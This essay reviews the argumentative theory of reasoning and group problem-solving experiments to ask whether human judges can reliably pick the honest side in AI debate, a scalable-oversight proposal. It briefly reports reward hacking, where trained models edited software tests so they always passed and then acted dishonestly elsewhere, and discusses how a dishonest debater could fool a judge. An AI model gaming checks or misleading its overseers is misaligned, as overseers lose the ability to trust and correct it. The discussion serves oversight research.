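# The argumentative theory of reasoning and the reliability of human debate judges

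## What debate between AI systems asks of a human judge

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a hypothesis in cognitive psychology that people reason chiefly to exchange arguments with one another. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who set it out in 2011, also argued that people judge other people's arguments more carefully than they produce their own. Some AI safety researchers are interested in that claim because of a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge may be a person who could not have answered the question alone, and the proposal works only if such a person can still tell which side has the better argument.

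### Why supervision gets harder

Developers train AI systems partly by having a person or a program rate their answers and actions, then making highly rated behaviour more likely. When a program can do the rating, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on software, nobody has to understand the work. Many tasks allow no such check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make a long series of choices, each with several plausible options, and follow rules that aren't in its instructions, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the finished work directly.

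Bad ratings also do more damage than letting one bad paper through, because training pushes the system towards whatever earns a high rating, deserved or not. Researchers call this reward hacking. Li and colleagues mention systems that learned to edit software tests so that they always passed, and some of those systems went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to software. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker model. After a while, the ratings kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. They could see the fall because they had kept the correct answers aside, but a developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising ratings.

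The general problem is called scalable oversight, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the content becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Debate mainly addresses the difficulty of the content rather than its volume. It is also still a research proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

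### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is meant for tasks whose results a human cannot judge directly, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. Some easier tasks are ones a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image. Others are ones a person cannot perform but can judge on sight, such as a robot's backflip. Irving and colleagues compare the gap between these two easier kinds to the one in computer science between problems that a computer can solve quickly (the class P) and problems whose proposed solutions it can check quickly (the class NP).

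In its simplest form it has five rules:

1. Both AI systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the whole exchange, and picks a winner.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

The instruction to the judge can be as simple as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Usually a single model plays both sides, just as some programs learned the board game Go by playing against themselves. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters often assign sides, however, so that one debater must argue for a wrong answer and they can count how often the honest one wins. After training, the debate can be dropped, and a user takes the answer that the system would have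 opened with. The judge's work is done by then, and the system has already learned from any bad verdicts.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, and a judge might give him the win at that point because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of considerations for and against each place, only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose because each thought it was their best chance. The hope is that this line is good evidence about all the arguments left unspoken.

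Go is the clearest example of how debate can help a human judge. If AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can answer with a countermove, the first can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when the novice counts the score. The novice can judge correctly without understanding the moves because Go has a scoring rule that the novice knows and neither player can dispute. Arguments in ordinary language have no such rule, so the human judge has to rely on their own judgment to decide which side won.

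### Lying and refuting

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on their central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, and they hope training will then settle into a state where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They did not try to prove the claim for human judges, and they write that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Eight years later, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still presents it as the central theoretical insight behind debate.

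The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human, and the debaters revealed pixels instead of arguing in language. The classifier was trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and each named a digit in advance, one truthfully and one falsely. They then took turns revealing three pixels each. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time when the liar did not have to commit to a digit beforehand. This is fair evidence that an honest debater can have the advantage even when a liar chooses half of what the judge sees. It is much weaker evidence about human judges, because a revealed pixel cannot be false and the classifier was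 trained only to read pixels.

When one debater lies, the other has to find the flaw in the lie, and the human judge has to recognize it as a flaw. The debaters are about equally capable, since the same model usually plays both parts, and they improve together, but the judge does not improve with them. If the judge cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one, honesty is no longer an advantage, because a dishonest debater can invent flaws in a true answer as easily as an honest one can find them in a false answer.

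In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, one side proposed a solution to a mathematics problem and the other side criticised it. The critic's messages grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to 150 words restored the balance, and debate training then kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer than training without a critic did. The judge was a language model, however, and human judges have different weaknesses that are harder to correct with retraining or a word limit.

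OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the human judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors know less than either witness but may still be able to tell who has the better argument. The same page acknowledges that humans "might simply be poor judges", either because they cannot decide even the simplest disputed fact or because they believe what they want to believe. Recent results are consistent with both possibilities. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people without expertise in the topic picked the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading an AI debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards.

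### Finding an answer and recognising one

In a debate between AI systems, the systems produce the arguments and the human judge only evaluates them. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), describes people as "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments. They look mostly for reasons that favour the view they already hold, a tendency known as myside bias, and they do not examine those reasons very hard. He describes them as "objective and demanding" when they evaluate other people's arguments, especially arguments against their own view. If this production–evaluation asymmetry is real, debate gives the judge the easier task, and the one people do better. A judge who would never have found the right answer may still recognise it once somebody else explains it.

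A well-known puzzle shows how much harder it can be to find a correct answer than to recognise one. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, pooled results from 118 studies that used a three-question quiz containing this problem, and found that 32% of 41,004 people solved it.

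Checking the answer takes no algebra. Five cents and $1.05 add up to $1.10, and $1.05 is a dollar more than five cents. Practically every adult can do both sums, so nearly everyone can recognise the right answer, including the two thirds who did not find it.

However, people who are able to check an answer don't always do so. The blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) quotes at length the results of the psychologists Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick, who tried many ways of getting people to look again at the problem. In one untreated group only 13% got it right, and a warning that many people miss it raised this to 23%. Telling people that the answer was not 10 cents raised the success rate by roughly 20 percentage points, yet many still failed. In another study, asking people to consider whether the answer might be 5 cents more than doubled the success rate, but only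 to 31%. When people were told simply to enter 5 cents, 77% did so, and some of the rest still answered 10 cents.

These numbers are discouraging for anyone who expects people to recognize a correct answer on sight. But the people in those studies saw the answer without any argument for it, and nobody pointed out to them that a dollar and ten cents differ by only ninety cents. A debate would include that objection. Mercier reports that when groups discuss problems of this kind, one member who has the right solution nearly always convinces the others, which suggests that an argument often gets people to do a check they already know how to do but would otherwise skip.

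Now take a question where the judge lacks the concepts. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their dispute down to a single step (the idea that a debate can always be narrowed in this way has a large literature of its own), and the step comes from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them:

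- The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
- Forgetful functors are unique.
- Left adjoints are unique.
- Therefore the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

Bob accepts all four lines. Alice accepts the three premises and says that the conclusion is the first mistake in the proof. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still rule against her, because the conclusion seems to follow from the form of the sentences alone. The ruling would be the same if nonsense words replaced the technical ones. As with the bat-and-ball problem, the judge can check this step.

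A small change to the example removes the judge's check. Suppose Alice says that the first mistake is the third line. She argues that mathematicians can construct free groups in more than one way and that the constructions yield different objects, so the left adjoint cannot be unique. Bob answers, correctly, that the objects are isomorphic, meaning that their elements can be matched one to one with all the structure preserved, and that "unique" in this field means unique up to isomorphism. But a judge who has never met the idea can only see that Alice has pointed to two different things and that Bob insists on counting them as one, so Alice may well sound more sensible. Bob can try to teach the judge what an isomorphism is, but Alice can then dispute the lesson. Even a fair-minded judge who reads every line twice may still have no way to check who is right.

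One of Irving and colleagues' worries is that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. They add that people routinely reason with complex concepts "in ways that we cannot formalize", so a mechanical check of the wording would not settle the matter. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* similarly warns that a human judge may no longer be able to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are beyond a "reasoning horizon".

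The production–evaluation asymmetry concerns how carefully and fairly people weigh an argument, not whether they have the knowledge to weigh it. The bat-and-ball problem hardly tests that knowledge, since everyone can do the arithmetic. AI debate, however, is meant for questions where the judge may lack the necessary knowledge. If people reliably come to accept the five-cent answer once someone argues for it, is that any reason to expect them to side with Bob about the left adjoint?

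## Group problem solving before 2011: when the correct answer wins a discussion

Much of the early evidence that people accept a correct answer once somebody argues for it comes from experiments with small groups. Psychologists gave people a logic problem that nearly everyone fails alone, let them discuss it, and counted how many groups got it right. Group members weigh other people's reasons, as a debate judge does, but they also come up with their own, and the results don't always separate the two.

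### The four cards

Most of these experiments used the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 2 and 7. Participants must say which cards they have to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

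The answer is E and 7. Only a card that combines a vowel with an odd number can break the rule. The E might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K can't break the rule because the rule doesn't apply to consonants. The 2 can't either, because the rule allows any letter on the back of an even number.

About one person in ten gets this right. Budescu and Maciejovsky (2004), in *The Effect of Monetary Feedback and Information Spillovers on Cognitive Errors*, gave the task to 392 people over four studies, and 12.5% solved it. Most people pick the E but leave out the 7, and they often pick the 2 instead. Turning over the 2 feels like a test because a vowel on the back would fit the rule, but nothing on the back could break it. The 7 is easy to overlook because odd numbers don't appear in the rule.

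### Moshman and Geil's experiment

The best-known group experiment with these cards is David Moshman and Molly Geil's *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). They gave the task to 143 college students, with 32 working alone and 111 in 20 groups of five or six. Three of the 32 individuals (9%) chose the right cards, compared with 15 of the 20 groups (75%).

Half of the groups worked on the problem together from the start. In the other half, each member wrote down an answer alone before joining the discussion. Sperber's *Reasoning as a social competence* reports success rates of 70% (seven out of ten groups) for the first arrangement and 80% (eight out of ten) for the second.

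The groups whose members had first answered alone are more informative, because Moshman and Geil knew what each member had thought before the discussion. In three of those ten groups, nobody had chosen the right cards, and all three groups went on to find them. Copying can't explain this, since nobody had started with the correct answer. Pressure to conform is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have pushed members towards one of the popular wrong answers. In the transcripts, members typically built an argument together that was more sophisticated than what most individuals produced alone. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups did better because they reasoned together.

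Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few studies have observed group interaction directly, so it remains unclear how far members with the correct answer actually show the others how to solve the problem.

### How much "truth wins" can explain

The simplest account of why groups do well is that "truth wins", meaning that a group adopts the correct answer if any member has it, even when everyone else started out wrong. On this account, discussion only spreads an answer that somebody already has, and a group fails only when no member has it.

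That gives a prediction to compare with the 75%. If 9% of people solve the task alone, the chance that any one person fails is 0.91. The chance that five people picked at random all fail is 0.91 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.62. So the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.91⁵ = 38%,

and for a group of six it is 1 − 0.91⁶ = 43%. With 111 students in 20 groups, nine groups must have had five members and eleven must have had six, so truth wins predicts about eight successful groups. There were fifteen.

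The prediction already assumes that a correct member always persuades the rest, so persuasion can't explain the difference. Some groups must have found the answer during the discussion, or more than 9% of the students must have known it beforehand. There is some evidence for both explanations.

A group can assemble an answer that none of its members had. One person might notice that nothing on the back of the 2 could break the rule, and another might then ask what would happen if the 7 had a vowel behind it. Moshman and Geil's three groups without a correct member must have done something like this, unless one member solved the problem on a second look. Many similar cases appear in *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), which recorded 500 groups discussing the selection task by text chat. Of these groups, 64% performed better after the discussion than their members had individually.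 *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), a later analysis of the same chats, found that in 44% of the groups where at least one person ended up with the correct answer, nobody had started with it. The paper takes this as a sign that discussion does more than spread the best answer a member already had.

The other possibility is that 9% is too low. It is based on three people out of 32, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 25%. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier put the individual rate among Moshman and Geil's students at 10% to 20%. At 20%, the truth-wins model predicts that 67% of five-person groups and 74% of six-person groups will succeed, which nearly closes the gap. The groups with prior answers also point to a higher rate. Seven of the ten included someone who had solved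 the problem alone, compared with the four expected at a 9% rate.

Those seven groups come closest to the position of a debate judge, because in each of them people who had been wrong heard from someone who was right. Eight of the ten groups reached the correct answer, including three that had started without a correct member, so five of the seven that started with one succeeded. The rate that matters for AI debate is how often a listener who would have been wrong accepts the correct argument. Five out of seven is encouraging, but seven groups are far too few to estimate that rate. The 75% is a poor substitute because it also includes whatever the groups gained by working out the answer together.

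### Smaller effects, and auctions without discussion

Later experiments also found that groups beat individuals on the selection task, but by less. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, compared ordinary face-to-face groups with competitive auctions. Mercier and colleagues (2016) ran the task in Japan, partly to see whether discussion would still help in a culture said to discourage open argument. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, report the success rates from both studies. For comparison, the last column of the table below gives the truth-wins calculation for a hypothetical group of five.

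| Experiment | Correct alone | Correct in groups | Truth wins, group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil (1998) | 9% | 75% | 38% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) | 9% | 50% | 38% |
| Mercier and colleagues, Japan (2016) | 20% | 63% | 67% |

In the 2007 study the groups still did better than truth wins would predict. With an individual rate of 9%, a group would need seven or eight members for the predicted rate to reach 50%. The Japanese result, by contrast, is roughly what one would see if correct members nearly always persuaded their groups and nobody discovered anything new in the discussion, although some correct members may have failed to persuade while other groups found the answer together. Either way, discussion helped a great deal. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies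 in which people solved the selection task and estimated how well others would do on it. Most of them, specialists included, underestimated how much discussion would help.

The auctions help test what causes the improvement, because participants competed with one another and had no common goal. In Budescu and Maciejovsky's 2004 version, eight traders anonymously bought and sold copies of the four cards on a computer. At the end of each three-minute period, every complete pair of the correct cards paid a dividend. Of 96 participants, 16 (17%) solved the selection task before trading and 67 (70%) solved it after sixteen periods. In Maciejovsky and Budescu's 2007 study, people learned as much from auctions as from face-to-face groups, and the learning carried over to new reasoning problems.

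Most people can therefore learn to solve the selection task without exchanging reasons, which weakens the case for crediting argument with every gain that groups make. But the traders could tell from their dividends each period whether they were holding the right cards, and in half of the 2004 markets they received this feedback for each card separately. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute the learning to this payoff feedback and to the pooling of information among bidders. Debate judges don't get such feedback, and if they did, they would hardly need the debate.

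A follow-up study helps to separate the effect of discussion from that of feedback. In *Teams Make You Smarter*, Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues (2010) ran auctions in which the four bidders were either individuals or pairs who had time to discuss the problem before bidding opened. After each auction, individuals and pairs alike learned what they had earned. Everyone then worked alone on eight new versions of the task, with the correct cards in different positions. Among people who had failed the original problem, those who had bid in pairs solved 56% of the new versions after ten auctions, and those who had bid alone solved 28%. After thirty auctions the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Discussion therefore seems to have helped people reach the solution faster, though with enough feedback, people who had bid alone largely caught up.

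Competition in these auctions was also milder than in an AI debate. The bidders wanted the same cards, but none of them had to argue for the wrong ones, as a debater assigned the wrong answer must. In most of the group experiments, nobody had to do this either. Group members who defended the 2 generally believed it was correct, and they were no better at arguing than their listeners.

### Problems with an answer that people can demonstrate

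The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent much of his career studying when the correct answer wins a group discussion. He placed group problems on a continuum from intellective to judgmental tasks. Intellective tasks have an answer that people can show to be correct within a shared system such as logic or arithmetic. Judgmental tasks are questions of estimation, taste or value, on which nobody can show an answer to be correct to everyone present. The selection task is clearly intellective. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) uses the DeliData chats about that task, and also a clearly judgmental task, a classroom discussion of the ethics of using AI in hiring. The researchers could score the DeliData chats against the right answer, but they had no such answer for the hiring discussion.

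In general, the easier it is to demonstrate an answer, the fewer members must hold it before the group adopts it. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, describe Laughlin's models of this process for different points on the continuum. For a typical judgmental task, the best model is a two-thirds majority. For a typical intellective task, it is "truth wins", in which one correct member is enough. Between these is "truth-supported wins", in which a correct member needs one ally.

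Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) gave this property the name demonstrability, in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, and listed four conditions for it. The selection task meets them fairly well:

1. The members agree on a conceptual system. Here that is the everyday logic of "if" and "then". Agreement can fail even on this point, because somebody who thinks the rule also says that even numbers must have vowels behind them has a good reason to turn over the 2. The others can settle the matter by pointing to the wording.
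2. There is enough information to solve the problem. The rule and the four visible sides are all that anyone needs, and no one has to know what is on the backs.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it. Suppose a member says, "If there's an A behind the 7, the rule is false." To see that this is right, the others only have to know that A is a vowel and 7 is odd, and to look at the rule again.
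4. The member with the correct solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The demonstration takes a sentence or two, so time is rarely a problem. Confidence can be, since Aramovich and Larson found, as Trouche and colleagues report, that people who are alone in having the right answer may keep quiet if they feel unsure of it.

The fourth condition also rules out lucky guesses, because someone who guessed can't explain the answer. Guessing matters little in the selection task, where only one of fifteen possible combinations of cards is right. It matters more in yes-or-no problems. Massolo and Traversi had groups of four or five students decide whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically. When only one member had been right beforehand, the group gave the correct answer 27% of the time. Some of those lone members had probably guessed. This task is as intellective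 as any, so having a provable answer doesn't guarantee that group members can prove it to one another.

For AI debate, the third condition, the recognition condition, is the hardest to meet. A strong AI debater that is right should be able to demonstrate its answer, and training gives it a motive to do so. The researchers can give it time and provide the necessary information, but they can't as easily give the judge enough knowledge of the subject to recognize a correct answer. In the dispute over the left adjoint, mathematicians agree on the system, the definitions contain all the information needed, and Bob is able and willing to explain, but the judge still can't tell that the explanation is correct.

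A skilful demonstration can reduce how much an audience needs to know. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) recounts an example that the management researcher Nate Meikle uses, from the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman brought a piece of the rubber-like material from the space shuttle's booster seals to a meeting, squeezed it in a clamp and put it in a glass of ice water. It stayed squeezed, so it could not have sealed a joint on a cold morning. The audience needed no training in materials science to see that the piece had not sprung back. They did have to accept that a seal must spring back to work, but that is easy to explain. There may be no comparable demonstration for the left adjoint, and nobody can count on one for every question that an AI debate might depend on.

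It is also hard for an outsider to check whether a group meets Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. Researchers long had no measure of demonstrability, according to Meikle, who helped to develop a questionnaire for it. His team wrote 42 statements, such as "My group had a shared understanding of what we were trying to do", and kept the twelve that best matched the four conditions. About 200 people used these to rate a team they had worked in. But members who have confidently accepted a wrong answer will presumably also report that they recognised a correct one, so the ratings are least reliable on whether members can recognise a correct answer, which is the condition that matters most for a debate judge.

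### What happens when demonstrability varies

Laughlin's own experiments included problems that varied in how much of the answer a correct member could prove. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), ten letters stood for ten numbers, and solvers had to work out the code. They could propose a sum in letters and receive the result in letters. Suppose the numbers are 0 to 9 and A + D equals the two-letter number BF. Then B must be 1, because two different digits never add up to more than 17. A person who had not thought of this can follow it at once. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone.

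Groups did less well when they had to discover a rule from examples. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared four-person groups with sets of four people working separately. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at rejecting hypotheses that were no longer plausible, but only the second best at arriving at the correct hypothesis, which the paper calls recognition of truth. This is probably because one counterexample is enough to show that a rule is wrong, while any set of examples fits more than one rule. A member with the correct rule can show that it fits all the examples so far, but a member with a wrong rule may be able to do the same.

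This is mildly encouraging for debate, which relies on one side exposing the other's errors. But the groups could see the examples for themselves, and a counterexample helps only a listener who can distinguish it from a false one, such as Alice's two free groups.

Listeners have no such trouble with the selection task, and researchers had practical reasons to prefer it. Budescu and Maciejovsky say they chose it because psychologists had studied it extensively and because so few people solve it, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Discussion can produce that improvement only if people can follow the solution once they hear it. In later experiments, Trouche and colleagues openly looked for a limiting case in which arguments were most likely to decide the outcome. That is a sensible way to test whether a good argument, rather than a confident speaker, can ever change people's minds,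 but it doesn't show how often this happens on questions that weren't chosen for the purpose. On some problems, discussion has even favoured the wrong answer.

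## The argumentative theory of reasoning, 2011 to 2017

Mercier and Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason* (2011) that people evolved the ability to reason in order to exchange arguments. This would explain why most people fail the selection task alone, yet many accept the answer once somebody explains it. The traditional view, which Mercier and Sperber trace to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that reasoning helps individuals reach better beliefs and decisions by themselves. That view doesn't easily explain why people who stop to think about a mistaken first impression so often come up with reasons to keep it. Mercier developed the theory's predictions in his 2016 review, and he and Sperber extended the theory in a book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017).

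### What counts as reasoning

People constantly draw conclusions without noticing, for instance about how far away a cup is or what a sentence means. Mercier and Sperber call all of this inference, and they reserve the word "reasoning" for the small part of it in which a person considers a reason as a reason for a conclusion. For example, people reason when they tell a friend that their keys must be in the jacket because it was the last thing they wore, but not when they remember leaving the keys in a trouser pocket and look there.

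On this account, people judge reasons by intuition too. Most people find Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" convincing as soon as they consider it, although philosophers still argue about what makes it a good argument. Each step of a long argument has to seem right to the listener. Mercier and Sperber (2019) suggest in *Replies to Critics* that a student who understands a new mathematical proof could already make each inference in it, and that the proof adds the choice of inferences and their order.

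That fits the selection task, where the solution takes a few inferences that any adult can make. It also implies that being fair-minded isn't enough when a judge lacks an inference the argument depends on. For example, a judge who doesn't understand why two isomorphic groups count as the same object can't follow Bob's argument about the left adjoint.

### Why speakers and listeners both have to gain

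Mercier and Sperber define a trait's function as the effect that explains why the trait evolved and lasted. A trait can have several useful effects, and its design is a clue to the main one. People walk and run on their feet, but a foot that rests flat on the ground is better suited to walking. Mercier and Sperber look for similar clues that reasoning is better suited to argument than to solitary thought.

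Mercier and Sperber start from the premise that communication lasts only if both speakers and listeners gain from it. Speakers gain by influencing what other people believe and do. Listeners gain information that they couldn't easily have found themselves, but only if enough of it is true, and a speaker can often benefit from lying. Some animal signals are hard to fake, such as a deer's antlers, which only a strong animal can spare the energy to grow. Words take little effort to produce, so listeners need another form of protection, which Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. Listeners adjust their trust to the speaker's competence and goodwill, and they check whether the message fits what they already believe.

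Vigilant listeners also reject some true and useful messages, because they don't trust the speaker enough or because the message sounds wrong. A speaker can overcome this with an argument that starts from things the listener already accepts and shows that accepting the conclusion fits them better than rejecting it. Mercier illustrates this with a couple, Sarah and Martin. If Martin merely tells Sarah to take subway line B instead of line A, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. Martin then gets his message across, and Sarah avoids a wasted trip. Both gain as individuals, so the theory doesn't require people to argue for the good of the group.

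In their 2017 book, Mercier and Sperber added a second function of reasoning, justifying oneself. In *Most of what you think you know about human reasoning is wrong* (The Monkey Cage, 2017), Mercier gives the example of George, who has behaved rudely. If George can give a good reason, other people judge him more accurately and he keeps his reputation. In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (2019), Mercier and Sperber prefer to call their approach "interactionist" because it covers both social functions. A debate judge is concerned only with the older function, argument.

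### From the function to the predictions

A speaker who wants to convince somebody has no use for reasons that support the other person's view, so we should expect speakers to come up mostly with reasons for their own side. This tendency is the myside bias. In New Humanist's *Why do we use reason to reach nonsensical conclusions* (2017), Mercier and Sperber put it as, "Be your own advocate, not your own prosecutor." They prefer "myside bias" to the more common "confirmation bias" because people aren't inclined to confirm ideas they don't share, even when asked to.

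Speakers should also be undemanding about the quality of their reasons, because the other side will supply the objections. Suppose Sarah wants to rent an apartment in Soho and Martin prefers one in Brooklyn. Martin says that Brooklyn would shorten his commute, and Sarah replies that it would lengthen hers. He then points out that she goes to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. He could have prepared this reply beforehand, but Sarah might instead have said that her new route would be unsafe, or that she'd had the longer commute for years. Waiting for the objection she actually raises is easier than preparing for all of them.

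Mercier and Sperber also cite this lack of effort as evidence against the rival idea that people evolved to argue in order to show off their intelligence. Someone trying to impress would look for the best argument available, but most people offer the first passable one that comes to mind and try another if it fails.

Listeners have different interests. They should be demanding, because other people can mislead them if they accept bad arguments. They should also be objective, because rejecting good arguments out of dislike for the conclusion or the speaker loses them the information that made listening worthwhile. Mercier and Sperber write that a mathematical proof from a scoundrel is as convincing to "a competent audience" as the same proof from an honest person. In an experiment they cite, people evaluated equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted, and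 the source did not seem to affect their evaluations.

The word "competent" is important for AI debate because people who can't follow the proof have to rely on their trust in the scoundrel, which arguments were supposed to make unnecessary.

### When reasoning helps and when it doesn't

If the production–evaluation asymmetry is real, people should reason best when they spend as much time as possible evaluating other people's arguments. In a 2016 review, Mercier names two things that affect this: how much dialogue there is and how far the arguments conflict with what people believe. The table gives an example for each combination.

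| | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | Someone who feels sure that the ball costs 10 cents finds reasons to support that answer. | A shopper torn between two gadgets at the same price picks the one with more features, because that choice is easier to justify, and then finds it annoying to use. |
| Receiving an argument without discussion | Martin texts Sarah that Brooklyn would shorten his commute. It isn't enough to move her, she thinks of objections that he can't answer because he has no access to his phone, and she ends up keener on Soho. | Someone who feels sure of 10 cents reads a sound argument for 5 cents and changes their mind. |
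| Discussion | People who already agree give each other more reasons, examine none of them closely, and become more extreme. | Group members with different answers to the bat-and-ball problem argue, and the correct answer wins. |

People evaluate arguments mostly in the two lower situations on the right. In the other four, they mainly produce arguments, even if only in their own heads.

The claim in the middle row is the hardest to test, because whether an argument conflicts with a belief depends partly on how strong the argument is. Mercier argues that people who read a good argument without changing their minds evaluated it objectively, found that it didn't outweigh their existing belief, and then thought of objections that nobody was there to answer. He cites evidence that people evaluate arguments well in other settings and change their minds more readily when someone can answer their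 objections. This evidence is indirect, and his explanation makes unfair evaluation hard to detect. Even if he is right, a debate judge who weighs the correct argument fairly and then rejects it because of unanswered objections gives the same wrong verdict as one who never weighed it.

A debate judge doesn't quite fit anywhere in the table, because the judge watches others argue. That makes some of Mercier's conditions harder to meet. People are most demanding when they disagree with the conclusion, so a judge with no opinion has less reason to be strict, and a judge who leans towards one answer will be strict mainly with the debater on the other side. Yet according to the 2011 paper, people with an opinion to defend tend to treat opposing arguments as something to rebut, while people evaluate arguments without bias provided they have "no particular axe to grind". The judge who listens most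 carefully may therefore not be the fairest. Debate eases this problem by giving each debater a motive to attack the other's arguments, but the judge still has to evaluate the attacks.

Discussion also changes minds more than reading arguments does. Mercier reports that messages in favour of flu vaccination were largely ineffective, but discussions with experts significantly increased support for it. People in a discussion can raise their doubts and get answers, whereas a judge who only reads a transcript depends on the debaters happening to address those doubts.

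Mercier adds that the people in a discussion must share some incentive, even if only that they are all better off with accurate beliefs. Sarah and Martin, for example, will both have to live in the apartment. But in an AI debate, a debater assigned the wrong answer loses if the judge gets the question right. According to the theory, human listeners evolved among liars but could stop listening to anyone who misled them too often. A judge who has to pick a winner can't do that. The evolutionary argument therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge will gain from listening.

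### How good are people at evaluating arguments?

One of the commentaries printed with the 2011 paper was Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran's *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*. They objected that if people reason in order to persuade, discussion should make them better at defending what they already think rather than more willing to change their minds. They suggested that reasoning might be a kind of internal conversation used mainly to think things through. Mercier and Sperber replied that listeners need reasoning as much as speakers do, and that they had written more about speakers only because most of the research was about speakers. They also doubted that a tool for private thought would take the form of a conversation, since computer programs that reason typically produce arguments without back-and-forth between two sides.

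The philosopher Maralee Harrell, in *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments*, complained that researchers had defined all three skills too vaguely. Evaluating an argument can mean checking its content (are the premises true?) or its structure (would they support the conclusion if they were?), and a study of one may reveal little about the other. Her distinction applies to the dispute over the free functor, where the judge only has to check the structure if Alice accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion. If she attacks the third premise, the judge has to check the content but is unable to do so.

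Harrell also argued that untrained people are generally poor evaluators of arguments, and cited several studies that Mercier and Sperber had used to support their own view. In one, people's opinion of who had to prove their case depended on who spoke first. In another, participants mistook harmless repetition for circular reasoning. Mercier and Sperber answered that the first speakers had opened with contentious claims, such as one about abortion, so it was reasonable to expect more proof from them, and that the repetition wasn't harmless. They accepted that training improves some skills, such as diagramming an argument, but denied that ordinary arguing depends on those skills, just as people can speak fluently without knowing what a verb is.

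This is a good answer for everyday arguments. Mercier and Sperber say elsewhere in their response that most of the arguments people exchange are about such things as who left the door open or whether to walk or take the bus. But an AI debate about a long proof may well require the trained skills that they set aside.

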